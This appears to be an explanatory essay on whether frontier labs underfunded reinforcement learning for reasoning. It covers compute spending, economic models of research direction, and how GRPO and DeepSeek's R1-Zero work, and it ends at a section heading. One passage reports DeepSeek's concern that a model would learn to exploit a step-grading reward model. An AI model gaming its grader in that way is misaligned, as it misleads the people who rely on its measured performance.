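# Neglected lines of research inside well-funded AI labs as a source of capability jumps

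## The claim and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable ones. These frontier labs divide their money, staff and computing power among several lines of research. Up to 2023 they mainly trained models on ever larger amounts of text. During 2024 several of them began to put substantial computing power into reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model attempts problems and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. Models' scores on mathematics and programming tests then rose quickly.

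The industry was already rich when this happened. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and development. The new training cost far less. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for the reinforcement learning used in R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers a year of work at one company and the other a single stage of training at another, but the gap is wide. The gains were also large. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, while its earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. If gains of that size were available so cheaply, it is odd that such rich companies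 had not already achieved them.

One answer is that the labs had neglected the approach, and that the neglect is what made the gains cheap. In its full form this answer contains three claims:

1. Underfunding: before 2024, a further dollar spent on reinforcement learning for reasoning would have improved models more than a further dollar spent where the labs were actually spending.
2. Cause: labs then moved money and computing power into that line of research, and this redirection produced the gains of 2024 and 2025.
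3. Generality: when a well-funded field leaps ahead, the usual reason is a redirection of this sort and not growth in its total spending.

Each claim can be true without the others. Labs may have neglected reinforcement learning for years and still owe most of the gains to something else, such as letting models write for longer before they answer. Or the money may have caused the gains even though labs had not underfunded the method before. If earlier models were too weak to learn from it, spending on it in 2021 would have achieved very little, and the labs increased funding at about the right time. A small budget does not prove underfunding, because labs rightly spend little on many ideas that do not work yet. One case in AI, however clear, cannot establish how funded fields usually behave. The general pattern could also be real even if reasoning models are an exception to it.

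### How labs build a language model

A lab begins by pretraining a model on a huge amount of text. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When the prediction is off, the training process slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

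Labs then train the model further, typically by showing it examples of good answers and then using human preferences to steer its tone and conduct. Since 2024 they have added the stage relevant here, in which the model writes out a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) and a program checks whether the final answer is right. A model that has had a lot of this training is called a reasoning model. The stage builds on an existing base model. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an experimental version went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning alone, starting from a base model the company already had.

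Using a trained model is called inference. Every answer takes some computation, and a long chain of thought takes more than a short one. A lab can therefore get better answers by using more computation either once, during training, or each time somebody asks a question.

All of these lines of research use compute, the amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on numbers). Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, the model beneath R1, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. One H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 30% of that speed, which is normal for large training runs, a single chip would need a little over 300 years to train the model. Labs therefore use thousands of chips at once, and much of what "funding" a line of research means inside a lab is how many chips it gets and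 for how long.

Only a minority of that compute goes into the training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at about a tenth for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data, models that OpenAI never released and other research. A reasoning stage that cost only $1 million to run may therefore have required much more spending on failed attempts before anyone knew how to run it. A company that copies a known result can skip many of those attempts.

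### Benchmarks and factors of ten

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring. One is AIME, a math exam with fifteen questions that each have a number as the answer. To test programming, OpenAI simulated contests from the website Codeforces, where GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and o1 did better than 89%.

A score also depends on how the test is run. The 74% that OpenAI reports for o1 is for one attempt at each problem. With more inference compute, the same model scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when it used a separately trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. Benchmarks also stop showing which model is better once most models score close to 100%, so for long comparisons researchers combine many tests into an index with no fixed maximum.

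Compute varies so widely that charts of it nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, pretraining compute grew by a factor of a million from OpenAI's GPT-1 to its GPT-4, or six of these tenfold steps.

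The scale matters because capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Dario Amodei illustrates this with invented figures in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that cost $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, one that cost $10 million 40%, and one that cost $100 million 60%. Each step adds 20 points, but the first costs an extra $9 million and the second an extra $90 million. On a logarithmic chart the three models lie on a straight line, which looks like steady, healthy progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns against this reading, because a straight line on such a chart means that costs must grow exponentially to keep improvement constant.

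The same arithmetic favors a young line of research. Increasing its budget tenfold, from $100,000 to $1 million, costs $900,000, which is a small sum for a company with a budget in the billions. The same tenfold increase for a line that already receives $100 million costs $900 million. If both lines gain about equally from a tenfold increase, which may not be true, the young one is by far the better investment until its budget catches up.

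### Amodei's "crossover point"

The clearest first-hand statement of the claim rests on this reasoning. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made it in an essay published in January 2025, a week after R1 came out. He wrote that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and so "we are still very early on the scaling curve". All companies were spending little on it, he said, and raising the sum from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for very large gains. He called this a "crossover point", when a powerful new method was still cheap to scale up, so several companies could for a time produce good reasoning models. He expected that to end quickly, as everyone moved to budgets of hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

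Amodei had a stake in the matter. He runs a lab that competes with both OpenAI and DeepSeek, and labs raise money on the expectation that more spending will bring better models. He also says his main purpose is to defend American export controls on chips. Many people had taken R1 as a sign that a company could do without masses of advanced chips, and Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17%. The case for controls is stronger if R1 was cheap only because its method was new, and if the next models will need far more hardware.

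That is a reason for care, not dismissal. Amodei knew what such training cost at his own company. Epoch AI points out that he presumably knew less directly about other labs, and that the $0.1 million and $1 million figures may describe real models or be hypothetical. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher outside the labs, agrees with Amodei about the low starting point. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also argues that such large scale-ups were possible because they began from a very low base, though it is more pessimistic about what comes after.

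The passage mostly supports the claim about cause. Amodei does not say that labs had been wrong to keep reinforcement learning small in earlier years, so the passage does not establish that it was underfunded. He also does not treat shifts of this kind as the usual source of progress. He writes that they happen "every once in a while", while labs more regularly increase their spending on training and find efficiencies that make each dollar go further.

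### Jumps and changes of slope

Scores can rise fast because of a one-time jump or because of a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose an index of AI ability has long climbed by 10 points a year and is due to reach 140 at the start of 2024. If a new model scores 170 on that date and progress then continues at 10 points a year, the jump is three years, since the extra 30 points would have taken three years at the old rate. If the new model scores 140 but the index climbs by 20 points a year from then on, the slope has changed without a jump.

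| Start of year | Old trend | Jump of three years | Slope doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 140 | 170 | 140 |
| 2025 | 150 | 180 | 160 |
| 2026 | 160 | 190 | 180 |
| 2027 | 170 | 200 | 200 |
| 2028 | 180 | 210 | 220 |

The two histories are level at the start of 2027, but the difference in their paths matters for the claim about cause. Labs can use up the easy gains from a neglected line of research, so those gains alone should produce something like the jump, perhaps spread over a year or two while budgets catch up. A lasting increase in the slope needs a cause that keeps operating.

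AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances across the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where the best programs in 2007 gained a bit over five years' worth of progress at once. Real data can also show a jump and a change of slope together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that, on three of the four measures it examines, reasoning models made a one-off gain and then followed a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Those three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming.

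Redirecting effort within a lab may not cause a departure from trend. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that AI companies constantly revise their priorities and move effort between areas, so the long-run trend already includes the effects of many earlier redirections. Each may look enormous to people inside the company, but together they produce a fairly straight line, which would have bent downwards without them. On this view, reinforcement learning probably raised progress somewhat above trend in 2025, but not by nearly enough to count as a massive break. If that is right, moving money to neglected work could be what normally drives progress in a well-funded field and still be a poor explanation of its jumps.

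### Rival explanations

Four other accounts of the same gains compete with redirection.

- Total spending was growing so quickly, with training compute rising about fourfold a year on Epoch AI's estimate, that models would have improved a great deal however the labs divided the money.
- Researchers found a better idea, which Epoch AI very roughly values at ten times as much pretraining compute on some benchmarks, and the idea would have paid off on a modest budget whether or not large sums followed it.
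- Base models became good enough for a method that had failed on weaker ones, a condition Amodei himself attaches when he says that companies need a strong pretrained model to start from.
- Reasoning models use much more inference compute for each answer, and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also publishes on AI, attributes more than two thirds of their improvement to this.

None of these excludes the others. Somebody has to have an idea before a lab can fund it, and testing it takes compute. Using more compute on long answers helps only if the model can make use of the length, which is part of what the reinforcement learning teaches it. How much each factor contributes is also disputed. Epoch AI compared two of Anthropic's Claude models and estimated that the reasoning training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, with wide uncertainty.

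A lab's total spending and the size of its main training run can move in different directions. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern. The company's total spending on compute still kept rising, to a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly three times the 2025 figure. So we cannot tell from the growth in total spending alone which line of research received the money.

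Dates do little to separate the remaining explanations because, as Epoch AI notes, heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Cases where only one of these changed are better evidence. DeepSeek's experiment comes close, since it tested the same base model on the same exam before and after reinforcement learning. But the model's answers grew longer during training, so inference compute rose along with the score.

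## How a line of research stays small inside a rich lab

Whether labs underfunded reinforcement learning for reasoning depends on how they divided their compute. Labs rarely publish that division, so outsiders have to piece it together from financial documents, interviews and former employees' accounts.

### Where the compute goes

A lab uses its research compute for final training runs, for generating training data, for basic research with no planned product, and for small experiments that test an idea before researchers commit months of a data center to it. A new line of research normally starts as basic research or a small experiment and reaches a final run only after it has shown results. Teams therefore compete mostly for the compute that produces no released model.

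OpenAI's largest compute expense in 2024 was training and research, which Epoch AI estimates at $5 billion. The estimate is based on figures that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists also saw. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running its models for users, and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which brings research compute to $2 billion. It combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them. OpenAI's figures include a projection for the last quarter of the year, so they are approximate even before any assumptions.

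Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which used somewhere between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges give a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, though all three values are unlikely to be at the same extreme. All the final runs together came to roughly $500 million, hence the share of about a tenth. For the reasoning models, including o1, the institute could only assume that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute, so outsiders know very little about the budget for reasoning training, which matters most here.

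Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a firm pays for training before it releases the model. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars using the chips' peak speed, the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, and the hourly rental price. For example, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on chips working at 25% of their peak speed takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour.

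| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on research for Hailuo.

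Shares of spending also differ from shares of compute. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of the compute than of the bill. Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends much of the run writing out its attempts. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning reaches 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. On these assumptions, a dollar spent on reasoning training buys considerably less compute than a dollar spent on pretraining.

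None of these estimates divides the remaining 80% or 90% among experiments, generated data and basic research, so they cannot show what reasoning research received in 2022 or 2023. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives 35% of a leading company's compute to research experiments and 20% to generated data, but this is a projection for later years.

A team can also gain chips while its share of the lab's total stays the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A team that held 1% of them throughout would have gone from 1,000 chips to 17,000 in two years without taking any from another team. Growth in total spending would therefore have produced some of the growth in reinforcement learning budgets even if no manager had redirected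 anything.

### How reasoning research grew at OpenAI

OpenAI worked on reasoning for years before it released a product based on it. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, describes the early history in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He says that in 2020, when OpenAI had just trained GPT-3, its researchers considered more pretraining essential for reaching GPT-4 and were also starting to experiment with inference compute. OpenAI began to develop reasoning in earnest in 2021, after the group that founded Anthropic had left. It released o1 about three years later, in September 2024.

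Three members of the o1 team describe those years in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a Sequoia Capital interview from shortly after the release. Brown, who had earlier built poker-playing programs, says much of the research failed and the path was never clear. He says the company's leaders believed something in this direction had to work and kept investing through the setbacks. Lightman was less sure. He had spent most of his roughly two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve its models' math, partly by building special-purpose systems.

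The turning point for Lightman was a model trained with the new method that beat all of those systems on math tests. When the model got stuck, it would write in its chain of thought that something was wrong and go back to try another route, which he had not expected from a program that predicts one token after another. Brown says the team had discussed at length how to produce this behavior. Eventually they let the model think for longer, as a baseline for comparing other ideas, and the behavior appeared largely by itself.

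The group's members came from several older lines of research. Akkaya had joined OpenAI to work on robotics, which she once thought was the way forward. OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 has 21 "foundational" researchers, including co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and seven leaders, with Jerry Tworek in overall charge. Two of the other leaders, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, are now the company's chief scientist and chief research officer. The work clearly had senior backing by the time it was finished, but the list doesn't show when that backing arrived.

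How the group got its chips is less clear. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, describes researchers at OpenAI applying to top executives for computing "credits". Lightman's first-hand account fits such a system. He says OpenAI is guided by data and pursues a direction when the trends start to line up. If executives were already rationing chips this way before o1, a team with an unproven idea had to produce a persuasive result on a small allowance before it could get a large one.

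Not everyone at OpenAI was persuaded even then. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview, Brown recalls someone who left for a competing lab after OpenAI had discovered the method but before it announced o1. That person later told him they had thought OpenAI was overrating the new models.

### Whether labs neglected it

Within reinforcement learning, the line of research that stayed small combined a language model with rewards that a program could compute by checking an answer. The field as a whole was never neglected. Brown told Sequoia Capital that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, was "the hot thing" from about 2015 to 2019. DeepMind used it for AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and OpenAI used it for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. According to Contrary Research, OpenAI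 Five trained on 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores, and played the equivalent of 180 years of the game against itself each day. From 2022, labs also used reinforcement learning with human ratings to make chatbots follow instructions.

Before deep reinforcement learning was neglected, Brown says, it was fashionable, and many researchers wanted programs that learned from scratch. They regarded learning from human data as an impurity, which is partly why training on huge amounts of text attracted little attention outside OpenAI. Then GPT-3 succeeded without deep reinforcement learning, and many people lost faith in reinforcement learning and moved away from it. OpenAI's o1 later combined the two methods.

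It is harder to say whether labs were wrong to keep the combination small. One reason to think they were is that the decisive step looks simple in retrospect. Lightman remembers Brown asking several times during the project why they didn't let the model think for longer. They would try it, the results would improve, and Brown would look at them as if it were strange that they hadn't already done so. If the team had not yet run such a basic experiment, more people and chips might have let them run it sooner. The person who left for a competitor also shows that insiders could see early results and still underrate them.

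A small budget is often the right one for an idea that hasn't worked yet. Suppose a lab has ten ideas, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. A pilot costs $1 million and a full-scale attempt costs $100 million. Running ten pilots and then scaling up the one that works costs about $110 million. Scaling up all ten from the start costs $1 billion and produces, on average, the same single success. Afterwards, the lab will look as though it underfunded the winning idea, because people overlook the nine failures that started with the same small budget.

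This arithmetic holds only if a pilot correctly shows whether a method will work. Some methods fail on a small scale and work on a large one, perhaps because they need a better base model, and a lab that judges them by small trials will keep rejecting them. So the disagreement is largely about what small experiments could have shown in 2021 or 2022.

The interviews suggest that the small budget was reasonable in the early years. OpenAI's leaders kept funding the work through repeated failures, and the researchers describe lacking a method that worked rather than the money to scale one up. But Brown, Akkaya and Lightman were discussing a successful product their employer had just launched, and they had little reason to complain publicly about how the company had treated them. Their account doesn't settle whether the budget was still reasonable in the last year or so before o1, when they had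 a method to scale.

### Why competitors crowd into the same work

Even if OpenAI chose sensibly, the field may have underinvested. Three economic models help explain why competing firms leave valuable research undone.

Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* models researchers who choose between improving a technology already in use and improving an alternative that nobody buys yet but that will become useful later. Each improvement builds on earlier ones, and whoever makes the newest version takes the profits until somebody betters it. Improving the current technology earns money immediately, but an improvement to the alternative earns nothing until the market switches, and by then a rival will probably have surpassed it. Profit-seeking researchers therefore crowd into the current technology, and growth is slower than it could be. Acemoglu finds that diversity among researchers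 partly remedies this, since some will work on the alternative because it interests them or because they believe in it more than others do.

In *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus model firms choosing among inventions that differ in value and difficulty, where each invention makes others possible. They find two distortions. Firms rush towards easy projects to beat rivals to them. Firms also undervalue an invention that makes later ones possible if competitors will collect much of the benefit. Patents and prizes don't generally correct the direction of research, because setting the right rewards requires knowing the value of inventions that nobody has pursued.

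In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani show that firms can crowd into the same research problems even when an inventor captures the full value of an invention. A firm that joins a race considers its own chance of winning but not how much it lowers everyone else's. Too many researchers therefore work on the most rewarding problems and solve them too early, while other problems wait.

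In a simple example, two labs can each work on a problem worth $100 million or one worth $60 million. Each lab has a 50% chance of solving the problem it chooses, and if both solve the same one, each is equally likely to be first. If both choose the $100 million problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one solves it, so each lab expects $37.5 million. A lab that switched to the other problem would expect $30 million, so neither switches. Together they expect $75 million, but they would expect $80 million if they worked on different problems.

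Both labs in the example are maximizing their own returns, but another dollar would do more good on the problem they ignore. A field can therefore underfund a problem even when every company in it is spending in its own best interest. Saying that labs made a mistake is a stronger claim, because it means they misjudged what would have benefited them.

The assumption that rivals share in the benefits of a discovery fits AI well. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI worked on reasoning for years, and that the approach then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months. Denain and Wu list several ways this happens, including publications, rumors, training on a competitor's outputs and simply knowing that something is possible. A lab that pays for exploration therefore loses much of the return to its rivals. Acemoglu describes this problem, as do Bryan and Lemus.

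Other assumptions fit less well. Several labs can sell similar AI models at the same time, so a lab that comes second can still earn part of the reward, which weakens the crowding effect in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. Acemoglu assumes a long wait before the alternative becomes useful. That fits a speculative new kind of AI model better than reasoning in 2023, because OpenAI could put reasoning into a product as soon as it worked. All three economic models also concern rivalry between firms. An executive dividing chips among teams in one company has no reason to let them race each other wastefully, so a refusal inside a lab needs another explanation, such as a scientific disagreement or the incentives of individual managers.

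### Refusals and new companies since 2025

Tworek, who led the work on o1, now makes a similar complaint about the research he wants to pursue next, continual learning. In continual learning, a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it already knows. He left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, saying that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". The Irish Times, citing people close to him, reports that leaders rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute say that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought the existing kind of language model was more promising.

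Two leaders of the o1 project reached opposite conclusions about the same proposal. An outsider can't tell from the refusal alone whether Pachocki is repeating the sort of error that kept reasoning research small or turning down a bad idea.

The same report, which draws on ten current and former employees, describes a wider pattern. Several people close to the company said that researchers outside language models were often denied credits or given too few to test their ideas properly. Teams working on image and video generation also felt neglected. Chen rejected this picture, saying that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects started by individual researchers. Both sides may be right, because a company can spend most of its compute on long-term research and still devote nearly all of that to language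 models. After OpenAI abandoned video generation, its president, Greg Brockman, defended this concentration in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, arguing that the company's core language models were the right architecture to bet on.

Tworek extends the criticism to the whole industry. He says all the major labs are refining the same Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and selling products that most users can't tell apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He blames the race to have the best model, organization charts that make it hard to work across teams, and salaries so high that researchers avoid risking their jobs on projects that are unlikely to succeed. The first resembles the economists' races, but the other two are failures inside a company, which the economists'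 models leave out. Tworek's forecasts warrant some caution, too, since he once expected that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead straight to human-level general intelligence and now thinks continual learning and better perception are also necessary.

McGrew expects the opposite of what Tworek hopes for. He told Sequoia Capital that by 2035 there would probably be no fundamental idea beyond Transformers, large-scale pretraining and reasoning, with models that handle images and other media developing alongside. If he is right, labs should keep their budgets for radical alternatives small, and giving more money to most of the researchers who now feel neglected would achieve little.

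Some of those researchers have found money elsewhere. David Silver, a central figure behind AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind to lead Ineffable Intelligence, which was formed in November 2025 (Fortune, 2026). A DeepMind spokesperson called his contributions "invaluable". The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, in Europe's largest seed round to date, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised it. Fortune (2026) reported that by September the company had chosen a leader for its reinforcement learning work who had held the same role on AlphaStar, DeepMind's game-playing program.

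Ineffable wants to go further than the labs that built reasoning models. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia describe a system with no pretraining and no imitation of people, which would learn everything from the results of its own actions. Sequoia co-led the investment in Ineffable, so they have an interest in the idea's success. The plan revives the ambition to learn from scratch that Brown thinks led the field to overlook text training in the 2010s. It also does without the kind of strong base model on which o1 and R1 were built, so their success is weak evidence that the plan will work.

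Ineffable is still a useful case because its backers have called the approach promising before anyone knows the result. Most examples of neglected research come to light only after a success, when the failures are easy to forget. Ineffable's funding limits the comparison with early reasoning work, though. Its $1.1 billion is only about 2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, but roughly a thousand times the estimated cost of the reinforcement learning behind R1. Amodei argues that another million dollars could bring a very large gain while spending on a method is small, and Ineffable is already past that stage.

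## How reinforcement learning for reasoning works and what it gained

OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained o1, so the best public account of the method comes from DeepSeek, though OpenAI's version may differ. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced the training algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1.

### One training step

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when dividing 7<sup>100</sup> by 13, which is 9. The model writes eight solutions, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The solutions differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with 9 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, ignoring the reasoning. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

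DeepSeek calls its algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) GRPO gives each solution an "advantage", a number for how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group. For G solutions with rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of solution i is

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)) / std(r<sub>1</sub>, …, r<sub>G</sub>)

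where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula in this form for rewards of 1 or 0.

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. Two rewards are 0.75 above the mean and six are 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), or about 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73. Each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training therefore pushes strongly towards each of the two correct solutions and more gently away from each of the six wrong ones. The same calculation for other results gives:

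| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each correct solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong |

A correct solution gets the largest advantage when it is rare. But if all eight solutions fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Heavy spending on the method would therefore have achieved little with a model that nearly always failed.

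Larger groups help with hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts, 56% in 16 and 96% in 64. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per problem than older methods, because it scores each answer only against the others in its group. DeepSeek used groups of 64 in its 2024 paper and groups of 16 for R1.

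Every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a mistake that the model later fixed, training reinforces the mistake too. Over many samples, useful steps should appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so much of this noise averages out.

*DeepSeek-R1* also describes two approaches that were more elaborate. In one, a second model graded each step of the reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and they concluded that the model in training would inevitably learn to exploit the grader. The other was a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, in which a second network estimates which partial solutions are promising. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and the researchers struggled to train a network that judged partial solutions well enough for the model to keep improving. The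 simplest of the three approaches worked best, much as OpenAI's general method had beaten Lightman's special-purpose math systems.

### Limits on each update, and what GRPO added

DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 solutions at a time and then used them for 16 successive updates. By the last update, the model differed slightly from the one that had written the solutions. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the current model's probability of writing the text to the old model's. It also limits how far one batch can move the model. Once the ratio for a good solution passes 1 + ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses, making the solution more likely brings no further benefit. DeepSeek set a loose limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, with an ε of 10.

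The algorithm also slightly penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model close to its starting point.

Before GRPO, labs that trained chatbots on human ratings mostly used an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of memory and computation, and the prediction is especially hard for a long chain of thought because the model may later reverse what it has written. *DeepSeekMath* replaces the prediction with the group's average reward.

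GRPO made training cheaper and easier, but it probably wasn't essential to the gains of 2024 and 2025. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on math problems, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO was also almost a year old when R1 came out. In the 2024 paper, DeepSeek used it on a model with 7 billion parameters, limited each solution to 1,024 tokens, and scored solutions with a trained reward model. The trained model solved 51.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems. R1-Zero later solved 95.9% of a 500-problem version of the test, with a far larger base model, rewards from fixed rules, and a much higher limit on solution length.

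### The R1-Zero experiment

R1-Zero, an experimental model whose AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, remains the best documented large-scale case of the method. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek skipped the usual training on examples of good answers because its researchers suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

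The model was instructed to reason first and then answer, with no advice on how to reason. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions and 16 solutions per question, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions.

The AIME scores are averages over many attempts at each question on the 2024 exam. When DeepSeek took the model's most common answer instead, the final score was 86.7%. Training improved accuracy most on hard problems. On the three easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90%.

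The paper has since passed peer review. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature*, describes the same design and gives the same AIME scores. DeepSeek still made the measurements itself. Outsiders can test the finished model, which DeepSeek has released, but they would have to repeat the training run to check what happened during it.

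The gain of 62 points overstates the improvement over an ordinary chatbot, because a base model isn't meant to answer exam questions. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chatbot made from the same base, scored 39.2%, about 39 points below R1-Zero. But Epoch AI points out that V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier R1-style model. The gain over a chatbot without that help was probably between 39 and 62 points.

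Leaked exam questions could also explain high scores. DeepSeek removed about six million math texts that shared ten-word sequences with its tests, and it took its math training questions from competitions held before 2023. It concedes that paraphrased questions could have slipped through. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after DeepSeek had trained the models. The finished R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0, against 3.3 for V3 and 2.0 for GPT-4o, a gap too large for memorized questions to explain.

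It is harder to tell how much of R1-Zero's reasoning came from reinforcement learning. The web pages in V3-Base's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have learned good reasoning from them. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The method evidently works on a model that was not trained on a reasoning model's output, though the small model performed far worse than R1-Zero.

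R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought and scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 86.1% for V3. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on thousands of readable examples. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on about 800,000 examples, a quarter of which did not involve reasoning. R1 followed instructions about as well as V3 and scored 79.8% on AIME, only two points above R1-Zero. The extra stages made the model usable, but reinforcement learning alone had already produced nearly all of the improvement in math.

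### Why the reasoning gets longer

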